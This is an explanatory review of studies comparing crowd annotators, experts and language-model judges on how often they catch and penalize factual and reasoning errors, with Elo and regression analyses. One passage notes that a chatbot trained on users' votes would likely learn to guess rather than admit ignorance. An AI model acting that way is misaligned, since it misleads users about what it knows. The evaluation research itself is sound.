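# Factual and reasoning errors that human annotators miss and language-model judges penalize

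## What does it mean to miss an error, and what does it mean to penalize one?

Companies that build chatbots need to decide which of two answers is better, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Companies often pay people to read a question and two answers and pick one, and increasingly they use another language model instead. Several researchers have reported that people often reward fluent, confident answers that contain false statements or faulty reasoning, while language models penalize such answers more. Testing that claim requires knowing what a person or a model records by picking an answer, and what counts as an error.

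### Preference labels and their uses

A preference label records which of two answers a person or a language model chose as better overall. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of that name, describes a typical way of collecting these labels. An annotator writes a prompt, receives two responses sampled from the model, and chooses between them using the company's criteria. Some collectors ask for a separate score for each answer, say from 1 to 5. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), collectors more commonly ask for a relative choice on a graded scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A five-point scale allows ties, unlike an eight-point scale.

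Many of these labels come from crowd annotators, people hired through an online platform to rate or compare answers, usually without special knowledge of the subject and with little time per item. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired annotators on Prolific and showed them two outputs at a time. They asked for an overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever criteria the annotators thought important, and did not tell them to give truth more weight than style.

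Expert annotators are people chosen for relevant training, but studies differ widely in what they count as relevant. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, relied on Prolific's certification of medical professionals. Hosking and his co-authors labelled a set of answers themselves and put the word "expert" in quotation marks. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, required a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which is evidence of good English but little evidence that an annotator knows the facts in question.

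A language-model judge, or judge, is a language model prompted to rate an answer, compare two answers or list an answer's errors. The prompt typically contains the question, the answers and instructions, and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so careful experimenters run each comparison in both orders. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for every quality they asked about in *JudgeProfile*, a study of 21 judges and about 50,000 pairs of answers.

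One of the two main uses of preference labels is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer annotators would choose. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, say that most providers depend heavily on this method. A judge can also supply the training signal. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the chatbot produces a group of responses to the same query, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm uses the differences between the scores. If all the responses get the same score, the group provides no signal, even if half of them are wrong. Some developers also train the judge itself on another model's verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges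 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), smaller judges learn to match a "gold-standard" judge.

The other use is ranking. Arena, a public website, asks visitors to vote on models' answers, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model. This model assigns each chatbot a strength u, such that chatbot A beats chatbot B with probability

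u_A / (u_A + u_B).

The strengths that best fit all the votes determine the ranking, so it reflects whatever influenced voters' choices, good or bad.

### Three kinds of error

A factual error is a false statement about the world, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what comes before it, including mistakes in mathematics and code. For example, an answer might correctly give a train's speed as 60 kilometres an hour and its travel time as two hours, then conclude that it covered 30 kilometres. A source inconsistency is a statement that contradicts, or is not supported by, the text the answer was supposed to draw on, as when a news article reports 12 injuries and a chatbot's summary of it gives 20.

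Factual errors and source inconsistencies can occur separately. A summary that faithfully repeats a wrong number from an article contains a factual error but is consistent with its source. If the summary adds a true detail that the article never mentions, it introduces a source inconsistency but no factual error. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators to judge factuality regardless of what the request contained, and to judge separately whether the response misrepresented information in the request. They also had a category for self-contradiction, which fits best with reasoning errors because a reader can catch it from the answer alone.

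The distinction matters because each kind of error takes different work to check. To catch the wrong capital, a reader must know the right one or look it up. To catch the train mistake, the reader only has to redo the sum. Checking the injuries means going back to the article, which takes little knowledge but some patience. An annotator or a judge may be good at one of these checks and poor at another.

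### Noticing an error and acting on it

An error makes an answer lose a comparison only if the evaluator notices it (detection) and counts it heavily enough to change the choice (weight). An annotator may miss a false date in an answer, or may notice it and still prefer that answer because it is clearer, longer or kinder.

A simple formula helps to keep these apart. It is an illustration made up for this purpose and comes from no study. Take two answers to the same question, one correct and one with an error. The chance p that an annotator chooses the correct answer is

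p = d·a + (1 − d)·s

where d is the chance of noticing the error, a is the chance of choosing the correct answer once the error is noticed, and s is the chance of choosing it when the error goes unnoticed. If the answers are equally attractive apart from the error, s is 0.5, a coin toss.

Ana and Ben are two imaginary annotators. Ana rarely notices errors but nearly always acts on the ones she sees (d = 0.2, a = 0.95, s = 0.5). Her chance of choosing the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59. Ben usually notices errors but only slightly favors the correct answer when he does (d = 0.9, a = 0.6, s = 0.5). His chance is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.54 + 0.05 = 0.59.

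Ana and Ben both choose the correct answer 59% of the time. Nobody could tell them apart by their preference labels, however many they produced, because one observed number cannot determine three unknown ones. Reward models trained on Ana's choices and on Ben's would get the same share of votes for correct answers. A ranking based on either set of labels would rate the accurate chatbot about 1.44 times as strong as the inaccurate one (0.59 divided by 0.41).

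They need different remedies, though.

| | As they are | Someone points out every error (d = 1) | Instructions put accuracy first (a = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 59% | 95% | 59% |
| Ben | 59% | 60% | 90.5% |

A fact-checking tool would greatly change Ana's labels but barely affect Ben's. A stern instruction to put accuracy first would greatly change Ben's labels instead.

Style also affects the result, through the term s. Suppose the wrong answer is more confident and polished than the correct one, so that s falls to 0.3. Ana's chance of picking the correct answer drops to 43%, worse than a coin toss, though she is as conscientious as before. Ben's drops only to 57%, because he seldom has to rely on style alone.

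Real preference data show the same ambiguity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 crowdworkers described how an AI system should behave and then talked to several models. Truthfulness was the most requested quality, named by 49% of respondents. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 of the conversations and found factual claims in 12, of which 9 contained at least one error. In two instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. These users may have missed the mistakes or liked the answer for some other reason, and the recorded choice would look the same. A stated wish for accuracy doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because people don't always act on it. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), a set of experiments on users' attitudes to chatbot falsehoods, reports that people who say they favour accuracy often choose appealing but inaccurate responses.

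One PRISM user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The formula assumes that people notice only errors that exist, but annotators can also penalize a correct answer for an error they wrongly think it contains.

Researchers can't separate detection from weight using annotators' choices alone. The most direct method is to have the same annotator choose an answer and mark its errors. Comparing the choices made with and without a marked error then gives estimates of a and s. But asking people to look for errors probably makes them look harder than they otherwise would. Hosking and colleagues instead had one group mark errors and another give overall scores, then used a regression to estimate how much each type of marked error lowered the score. They also compared the crowd's marks with their own to see what the crowd had missed. Using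 separate groups avoids prompting the scorers to look for errors, but a small coefficient for factual errors could mean either that the scorers cared little about them or that they overlooked what the other group had marked. The coefficient combines detection and weight, and is probably closer to what a developer experiences in practice than to either one alone.

Cao and colleagues drew nearly the same line for judges, between perception and prioritization. Perception is how a judge compares two answers on single qualities such as clarity or correctness, and prioritization is how much each quality counts towards its final choice. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons, which suggests that much of the disagreement between judges is about priorities. But agreement was only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of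 the final answer, where random guessing would give about 50%. So judges that disagree about the winner often also disagree about which answer is more accurate. These comparisons are a coarser measure than detection, because a judge can rate one answer as more accurate without identifying any false statement in the other.

### Recall, precision and who decides what is true

When annotators or judges mark individual errors, researchers usually measure their recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that they flag, and precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. Suppose a set of answers contains ten errors. A crowd annotator flags five statements, four of them really wrong, for a recall of 40% (4 of 10) and a precision of 80% (4 of 5). A judge flags twelve statements, eight of them really wrong, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 67%. The judge finds twice as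 many errors but raises four false alarms to the annotator's one. Recall is close to the formula's d, averaged over many errors. The formula leaves out false alarms, which precision takes into account.

Calculating either number requires knowing which ten statements are wrong. The verdicts treated as true are called reference labels, and the people or models that produce them can be mistaken. Suppose the reference panel had recognized only four of the ten errors, and the judge had flagged three of those four. Nine of the judge's twelve flags would then count as false alarms, even though five of the nine mark real errors that the panel missed. The judge's precision would fall from 67% to 25%, and its recall would be 75%.

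Cecil and Freedman got a similar result with chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split the responses into short sections, which medical professionals, students in medical training, AI researchers and a GPT-5 judge checked for errors. Their first reference included only the 1,339 sections on which all the human annotators agreed. The annotators had found an error in just six of these. The judge flagged five of the six, but it also flagged so many other sections that its precision was 2%. Cecil and Freedman then used adjudication, a second review that settles items on which earlier labels disagree. When medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, the precision of the same flags was 90%, and it was also 90% when professional fact-checkers ruled on them. A single first-pass annotator had a recall of about 20% against either adjudicated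 reference.

The 90% figure also calls for some caution. The adjudicators saw the judge's comments before making their final ruling, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway them. The adjudicators also reviewed mostly sections that somebody had already flagged, so the count would usually have left out an error that every human and the judge missed. Still, this possible bias is small compared with the gap between 2% and 90%.

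Other researchers use stricter rules. *JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors for which 44 native speakers from four countries checked chatbot responses. It counts an error only if all its human validators agree on it. This keeps doubtful items out of the reference, but a judge can lose precision for flagging a real mistake that one validator did not know about.

One way to avoid the problem is to use planted errors, which an experimenter deliberately adds to an answer at known locations. Recall is then easy to compute, but precision remains harder because the answer may also contain unplanted errors.

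### The claim and its open parts

The claim is that p in the formula is higher for judges than for crowd annotators, meaning that judges more often choose a correct answer over a faulty one. Two of the sources for this claim are Wu and Aji, who planted errors in answers, and Li and colleagues, who analysed in 2024 which qualities of an answer correlate with people's and judges' preferences.

It is unclear how large the difference between human annotators and language-model judges is, or what causes it. Judges might detect more errors, give more weight to the ones they detect, or be less influenced by style when they detect none. The results may also be dated, because Wu and Aji tested GPT-4 and Claude-1, models from 2023, and judges have changed a great deal since.

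It is also unclear which kinds of error account for the gap between annotators and judges. Annotators could be missing factual errors simply because they don't look things up, which more time and a search engine might fix. That would not explain why they miss a reasoning error that anyone could find by reading the answer carefully.

It is unclear how far the difference extends beyond benchmark questions. Most adults could check an answer about the capital of Australia in a minute, and the fact very likely appeared many times in a judge's training data. But when a judge grades a long answer on the treatment of cystic fibrosis, or a short one on wedding customs in a Bangladeshi village, it may have no more information about the subject than the chatbot that wrote the answer.

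## How do crowd workers, experts and judges rate answers with planted errors?

Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and two language-model judges rate pairs of answers to everyday questions. Most of the answers contained planted errors. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the January 2025 conference version has the same ratings.

### The answers and the people who compared them

The questions came from a set of 80 that the developers of Vicuna, an early open-source chatbot, released for testing language models. Wu and Aji removed questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation, which take expertise to check, and role-play and writing tasks, which are largely a matter of taste. They believed the general public could easily understand the remaining 40 questions.

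GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question. Six were about 100 words long: a correct answer, an answer with one minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, a correct answer with spelling mistakes, and a correct answer in poor grammar. The other six were the same six types, at about 50 words each. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited them where necessary.

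One of the questions was "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" The correct answer recommended exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, relaxation and a support system. The answer with major errors recommended "drinking 10 cups of coffee a day", at least five hours of Netflix, seminars by a Dr. Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Readers without medical training could recognize this advice as doubtful. The answer with minor errors was much closer to sound advice, suggesting tennis, yoga or running a marathon, ten hours of sleep, and meditation with "a professional like John Zen". The ungrammatical answer began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly", but its advice was sound.

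Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs. With 40 questions and both orders of presentation, that gives 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji hired 377 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All had completed more than 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. Each worker made about 14 comparisons, so each comparison got roughly one vote. Workers could choose either answer or a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting.

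The 20 experts described earlier, who held English-language master's degrees, attended two tutorials on the criteria. Each then compared ten pairs, for a total of 200, at about two minutes per pair. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 judged the full set. Both models were prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

### From ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1000. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

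E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is A's actual score and E_A is its expected score. E_A again comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with the strength u of an answer rated R set to 10^(R/400). When two answers rated 1000 are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5, so a winner gains 16 points and a loser drops 16. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

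Only the gap between two ratings matters. The experts' ratings were 1162 for long correct answers and 892 for long answers with major errors, a gap of 270 points, which gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.675)), or 83%. The corresponding ratings were 1091 and 1025 for the crowd, 1320 and 979 for Claude-1, and 1482 and 861 for GPT-4. The same conversion gives the expected score of a long correct answer against each kind of long answer with factual errors:

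| Errors in the other answer | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 52% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| About three minor | 58% | 69% | 69% | 83% |
| About three major | 59% | 83% | 88% | 97% |

The bottom row most strongly supports the claim that judges penalize errors more than crowd workers do. When choosing between sound advice and advice to drink ten cups of coffee, crowd workers performed close to chance, while GPT-4 almost always chose the sound advice. A single minor error had little effect on any of the raters. GPT-4's lead over the crowd was 38 percentage points for major errors but only 8 for a single minor one.

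These percentages are calculated from the ratings, not counted directly. The crowd and the judges compared each pair of answer kinds 80 times, while the experts' 200 comparisons come to about three per pair. Wu and Aji defend the small sample by noting that each kind of answer appeared in at least 28 expert comparisons, and that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. The sample is large enough to take the experts' 83% seriously, but too small to distinguish their 54% from chance. The gaps between the experts' ratings may also be somewhat too small, because each kind of answer appeared in only 33 expert comparisons on average. By a rough calculation, a rating that starts at 1000 and moves in steps of this size covers only about four-fifths of the distance to its final level in that many comparisons.

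Wu and Aji describe the human annotators as indecisive because their ratings stayed close to 1000. The crowd workers' ratings ran from 921 to 1091, against 582 to 1482 for GPT-4. "Indecisive" is slightly misleading for the crowd workers, who declared a tie in only 9.3% of comparisons, compared with 20% for the experts, 5.2% for GPT-4 and 2.8% for Claude-1. Their ratings stayed close together because their picks largely cancelled out. Among the short answers, they rated those with one minor error (1002) above the correct ones (970), though the gap is small enough to be noise.

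Experts and judges both rated answers with major errors well below correct ones on average, but they often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Wu and Aji measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, but only 0.09 between the experts and GPT-4 and 0.08 between the experts and the crowd.

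### When length and grammar outweigh the facts

All the answers in the table above are about 100 words long and have no planted language errors. When the correct answer had some other defect, the judges did much worse.

GPT-4 rated long answers with about three minor errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096, which implies that it would choose the faulty answer 65% of the time. Claude-1 also rated the faulty answers higher (1182 against 1052). The experts rated the two about equally, at 1024 and 1029. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered GPT-4's rating by 386 points, the same drop as from putting three major errors into a short answer. Across all comparisons, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 68% of the time, the crowd 57% and the experts 52%.

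GPT-4 rated long answers with major errors above correct but ungrammatical ones (861 against 771), and so did Claude-1 (979 against 904). The experts rated the answers with major errors lower (892 against 1108), which implies that they would choose the correct but ungrammatical answer 78% of the time. Crowd workers rated the two almost equally (1025 against 1015). A developer who used either model to compare an accurate chatbot that writes clumsy English with a fluent one that makes major errors would probably have picked the fluent one.

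The judges preferred longer answers partly because they were prompted to consider the level of detail, and longer answers usually contain more detail. But they were not prompted to consider grammar.

Wu and Aji print one example of GPT-4's written reasons, in which it detected an error but gave it very little weight. It compared two answers to a question about resolving conflicts at work. The longer answer's recommendations included the "Ollivander Method", which involves a trust-building ritual and a magical solution. The shorter one gave ordinary advice with some language mistakes. GPT-4 wrote that the name Ollivander comes from Harry Potter, that this might be a misunderstanding or a typographical error, and that it "mildly affects the accuracy". It chose the longer answer for its detail.

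### Asking about accuracy alone

The crowd's 59% for major errors, like the same figure for the imaginary annotators Ana and Ben, has two possible explanations. The workers may have missed the errors, as Ana did, or noticed them and cared more about something else, as Ben did. A second experiment by Wu and Aji helps to distinguish between these explanations. They asked the crowd, the experts and GPT-4 to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and calculated an Elo rating for each. GPT-4 got a separate prompt for each quality. Annotators who notice errors but give other qualities more weight should still penalize the errors when they rate accuracy alone.

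Rating accuracy separately largely corrected GPT-4's rankings. On accuracy, short correct answers (1158) moved well above long answers with several minor errors (993), and ungrammatical correct answers (1018) moved above answers with major errors (794), so both of the reversals described above disappeared. GPT-4 could therefore tell which answers were more accurate, but length and grammar had outweighed accuracy in its overall ratings.

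The crowd's ratings stayed nearly flat. Long correct answers got 1056 for accuracy and long answers with major errors got 1030. These are the expected scores of a long correct answer when the question is only about accuracy:

| Errors in the other answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 54% | 63% | 61% |
| About three minor | 53% | 69% | 77% |
| About three major | 54% | 78% | 91% |

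When workers judged only accuracy, the crowd's figure for major errors fell slightly, from 59% to 54%, whereas Ben's would have risen sharply. The crowd behaved like Ana and, if anything, noticed less than she did.

The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose that anyone who detects an error, when asked only about accuracy, picks the other answer (a = 1), and that anyone who detects none picks at random (s = 0.5). Then p = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2p − 1. On these assumptions, the crowd detected an error in about 8% of the answers with major errors, the experts in 56% and GPT-4 in 82%. For a single minor error, the estimates are 8%, 26% and 22%. They are crude because real annotators also raise false alarms and the experts' sample was small. But they suggest that GPT-4 missed most minor errors, about as often as the experts did, in addition to misjudging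 how much weight to give errors.

Crowd workers penalized bad grammar only slightly. On the separate question about language, long correct answers scored 1036 with the crowd and ungrammatical ones scored 991, which implies that workers would prefer the well-written answer only 56% of the time. The figure was 66% for experts and 99% for GPT-4. Readers can see bad grammar without looking anything up, so ignorance of the facts cannot fully explain the crowd's flat ratings. Many workers may not have read the answers closely. The 20-second wait was too short to guarantee close reading, since most people need nearly a minute to read two 100-word answers. Wu and Aji themselves question how attentive the workers were.

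In GPT-4's separate ratings, too, a flaw in one quality seems to have lowered the scores for others. On accuracy, it still rated correct answers in poor grammar (1018) below answers with one minor factual error (1120). On language, it rated answers with major factual errors at 995 and correct answers at 1415, although Wu and Aji had planted no language mistakes in either.

GPT-4's accuracy ratings got worse when Wu and Aji asked for all three ratings in one prompt. Its rating for ungrammatical correct answers fell to 911, below answers with several minor errors (1054), and answers with one minor error (1221) overtook short correct ones (1146). With judges of that generation, it was therefore better to ask about accuracy separately. Doing so did not improve the crowd workers' ratings.

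### What later tests add

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of judges' biases, credits works including *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, with identifying fallacy-oversight bias, authority bias and beauty bias. Fallacy-oversight bias concerns a judge's ability to recognize logical fallacies, and authority bias is the pull of authoritative references. In Wu and Aji's experiments, factual errors lowered a judge's rating of an otherwise similar answer, but if references sway a judge, an invented one could raise the rating of a false answer.

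The judges in both of these comparisons are now outdated. A search of research preprints up to October 2026 found no repeat in which crowd workers, experts and judges from 2025 or 2026 rated answers with the same planted errors, though one may exist elsewhere. The later tests each cover part of the original comparison.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested both people and language-model judges. They changed a single character in short Chinese descriptions of pictures, so that each faulty description gave a person the wrong age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. In one condition, 25 university students and several language models saw the correct description next to the faulty one and rated the faulty one from 0 to 100. Because the errors were so easy to spot, the ratings mostly reflect how serious the raters considered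 each error.

According to the study's statistical estimates, the students gave about 26 points to a description with the wrong gender and 38 to one with the wrong colour, while GPT-4o gave 70 and 79. Neither the students nor the models had to score a flawless description, so it is unclear how many points they deducted for the error. The spread between error types is a safer comparison. The students' scores for the mildest and most serious errors differed by 34 points, and GPT-4o's by 17. The study tested students in a laboratory rather than crowd workers, and used errors such as the wrong shirt colour, so its results may not carry over to subjects like medical advice. Still, they are consistent with the view that people penalize errors once they notice them, and they don't suggest that language-model judges penalize errors more heavily.

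Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, though without human raters. They built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One answer in each pair was correct, and the other contained one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim, or a missing condition such as an exception or a contraindication. Seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were asked to choose the better answer overall.

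Most of the judges were right more than 90% of the time on most of the qualities tested. Another model checked 700 of their explanations for correct verdicts and found that 622 identified the planted error, which suggests that the judges were seldom right by luck. GPT-4 scored only 60% for a single minor error in 2023, but part of the difference may come from the test material and the prompt. A missing contraindication is a more serious error than a meditation teacher called John Zen, and the 2026 prompt asked for the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable", without mentioning detail.

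Judges chose the correct answer less often when the faulty one also had strengths. For 139 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the faulty one, leaving its main error in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose the correct answer 76% of the time, GPT-4o 60% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 51%. When the planted error was an invented fact, GPT-4o was right only 42% of the time. When the error was a missing condition, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 37% of the time. GPT-4 had failed at a similar trade-off in 2023, between a correct answer and one with more content.

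Language-model judges now differ in how much they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Gemini and Llama models preferred answers padded with filler, that Claude slightly preferred the shorter version, and that GPT-4o was almost neutral. Li and colleagues doubled the length of the wrong answer in 245 difficult pairs and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the right answer both before and after the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 85% of the pairs and GPT-4o in 20%. These figures exaggerate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues had selected pairs that at least one of the seven judges had already gotten wrong. But a judge that is neutral about filler when both answers are sound may still be swayed by it when the padded answer is wrong.

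Some material is hard for judges even without such tricks. In *ReFACT* (2025), a test built on plausible but false scientific statements, GPT-4o's comparative judgments were right only 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Judges of the same generation did well on other sets of planted errors, so a single detection rate for judges would mean little without a description of the errors.

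A capable judge can also miss an error because of its instructions. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, studied judges that score medical answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should or should not contain. They planted errors such as wrong doses and missed contraindications, and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, to check a sample. In 80% of reviews, the reviewers said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the rubric scores often stayed the same. In one case, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored no worse than the safe original. The rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact to check, but rubric writers can't list every mistake a chatbot might make.

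## How much do errors count in people's and judges' overall preferences?

Wu and Aji planted errors of their choosing and kept the rest of each answer much the same. In ordinary use, the errors are the chatbot's own, and a faulty answer may also be longer, friendlier or better organized than the correct one. Researchers have used regression to estimate how much errors count among these differences, both for people and for language-model judges.

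### How regression separates errors from other qualities

The researchers have someone label every answer for properties such as length, politeness and the number of errors. They then calculate the coefficient for each property that together best predict the overall verdicts from the labels. Errors get a large coefficient if faulty answers usually lose to otherwise similar answers.

When the verdicts are choices between two answers, the usual tool is logistic regression. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

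P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α_1·φ_1 + α_2·φ_2 + …

Here φ_i is +1 if A is better than B on property i, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the coefficient. If A is better on one property and tied on all the others, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i)). A coefficient of 0 gives 50%, meaning the property makes no difference, and a coefficient of 1 gives 73%.

Like Ana's and Ben's choices, the coefficient for errors combines detection and weight.

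### Severe errors in Arena conversations

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 5,240 real conversations from Arena. In each one, a user asked a question, received answers from two models and picked a winner. Li and colleagues left out ties and conversations with more than one turn, then sorted the questions into ten scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing, plus an eleventh group of unsafe requests.

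Arena's voters are users judging answers to their own questions, not hired crowd annotators. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly equipped to recognize a false one, though they know better than a stranger what they wanted.

The 32 judges were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30 open models. Each judge got the question, both answers and a short prompt asking which answer better addressed the question. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that each judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, averaged over both orders of the answers. The judges therefore chose without first writing out any reasons or checks.

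The regression used 29 properties. Most are general, such as whether the answer is clear, polite or authoritative. Five apply only to certain questions, such as whether the answer corrects a mistake the user made. The last three are the numbers of minor, moderate and severe errors, where a severe error makes the answer totally wrong. A program counted the words, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled everything else. The error counts combine factual errors, contradictions of the user's request, mathematical mistakes and coding mistakes, so the results don't show how much each kind counts.

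One user asked for a day in Paris with no museums and preferably vegan food. The first answer gave a simple schedule in 102 words. The second used 346 words, included a museum and scheduled dinner twice. GPT-4-Turbo found one moderate error in the short answer, and one severe, four moderate and one minor error in the long one. The user chose the short answer, which was better on all three error properties but worse on length and richness of information.

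This choice is weak evidence that errors matter more than length, because the short answer also did better at meeting the user's constraints, which is a separate property. The museum visit counted against the long answer both as an error and as a broken constraint. When properties overlap like this, the regression divides the effect between them, so the error coefficients may understate how much an error matters.

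This table gives the chance that an answer wins if it has fewer errors of one severity and is level on everything else, averaged over the scenarios:

| The answer has fewer | Arena users | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest among the other 31 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

The users' 62.9% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.53, and GPT-4-Turbo's 76.2% to about 1.16. An answer with a severe error might also have two attractive qualities that the sound answer lacks, each of which would win 58% of the time on its own (a coefficient of 0.32). The sound answer would then win 47% of users' votes, so two modest attractions would be enough to cancel out the error for them, but it would still win 63% of GPT-4-Turbo's votes.

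The last column shows that none of the other 31 judges penalized severe errors much more than the users did. This limits how far the results support a general claim about judges, and a developer who picked one of those 31 would have gained little. Li and colleagues also found that judges of similar size had similar preferences overall, and that fine-tuning a model to behave as an assistant usually changed its preferences little. This suggests that GPT-4-Turbo penalized severe errors more heavily because it was more capable, not because it was trained to value the truth, but they did not test this for errors separately.

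The figures for minor errors are weak evidence. The regression assumed in advance that every coefficient was probably close to zero, so it took a lot of data to move one away, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled only 0.23 minor errors per answer, compared with 0.59 severe ones.

If users vote carelessly or have different tastes, all their coefficients shrink, including the one for errors. The regression correctly predicted 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices but only 78% of the users', so inconsistent voting may explain some of the gap between their error coefficients.

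Ranking the properties within each group of voters largely avoids this problem, and shows that severe errors were important to both the users and GPT-4-Turbo. For the users, having fewer severe errors was among the three most favored properties in 8 of the 11 groups of questions, and came first in 4. The exceptions were advice, code and practical writing such as emails. For code, the users most favored answers that were novel, rich in information and long. For GPT-4-Turbo, having fewer severe errors came first in 8 groups and second in the other 3.

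Users also disliked answers in which the chatbot admitted its limits. Admitting limits was among the three properties users liked least in 9 of the 11 groups, but among GPT-4-Turbo's bottom three in only 2. A chatbot trained on the users' votes would probably learn to guess when it doesn't know, since a moderate error made users only slightly less likely to prefer an answer.

### When the judge also labels the errors

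GPT-4-Turbo penalized errors more than any other judge, but it had also decided what counted as an error. If it missed a false statement, the answer went into the regression as correct. A user who noticed the error and rejected the answer was therefore not counted as penalizing an error, and the miss didn't lower GPT-4-Turbo's own coefficient.

False alarms probably made the comparison more favorable to GPT-4-Turbo. If it misjudged a true statement as false, it would tend both to label the statement as an error and to vote against the answer. A user who knew the statement was true and chose that answer would look insensitive to errors.

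As a precaution, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a reference answer for comparison, but GPT-4-Turbo had also written the reference, so its judgments and the reference could share the same factual errors. They also let it flag answers it lacked the knowledge to check, and excluded those cases. Excluding them probably made the labels more accurate, but it removed many of the questions on which a judge is most likely to miss errors.

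Four authors then checked the labels for 50 conversations. They agreed with 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had flagged, a precision of 85%, and considered the list of errors complete for 90 of the 100 answers. These are good results for everyday questions. But the authors reviewed GPT-4-Turbo's list instead of making their own, and they could have missed errors outside their knowledge.

The two coefficients also measure somewhat different things. GPT-4-Turbo had previously detected every labelled error, so its coefficient mostly shows how errors it could detect affected its votes. The users' coefficient also includes errors they never noticed. The rough conversion applied earlier to Wu and Aji's results, d = 2p − 1, implies that users noticed and acted on about 26% of severe errors and GPT-4-Turbo on about 52%. So even GPT-4-Turbo seems to have often missed or discounted errors it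 could list when asked.

Wu and Aji's experiment has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4 wrote most of the planted errors, so it could probably identify them as false.

### Refusals and factual errors in crowd annotators' scores

Hosking and colleagues avoided this problem by having one group of crowd annotators mark the errors and another give the scores. Their first experiment covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, written by four language models or taken from the original datasets. The ten error types included refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, factual errors and inconsistencies with the source.

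Hosking and colleagues used a linear regression because the verdicts were scores from 1 to 5. Each coefficient is the expected drop in score when that type of error is present. They used a version called Lasso, which shrinks all the coefficients and sets the weakest to zero. Six of the ten error types had coefficients above zero. Refusal had the largest, and factual errors and source inconsistencies had much smaller ones. The other four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much people mind them.

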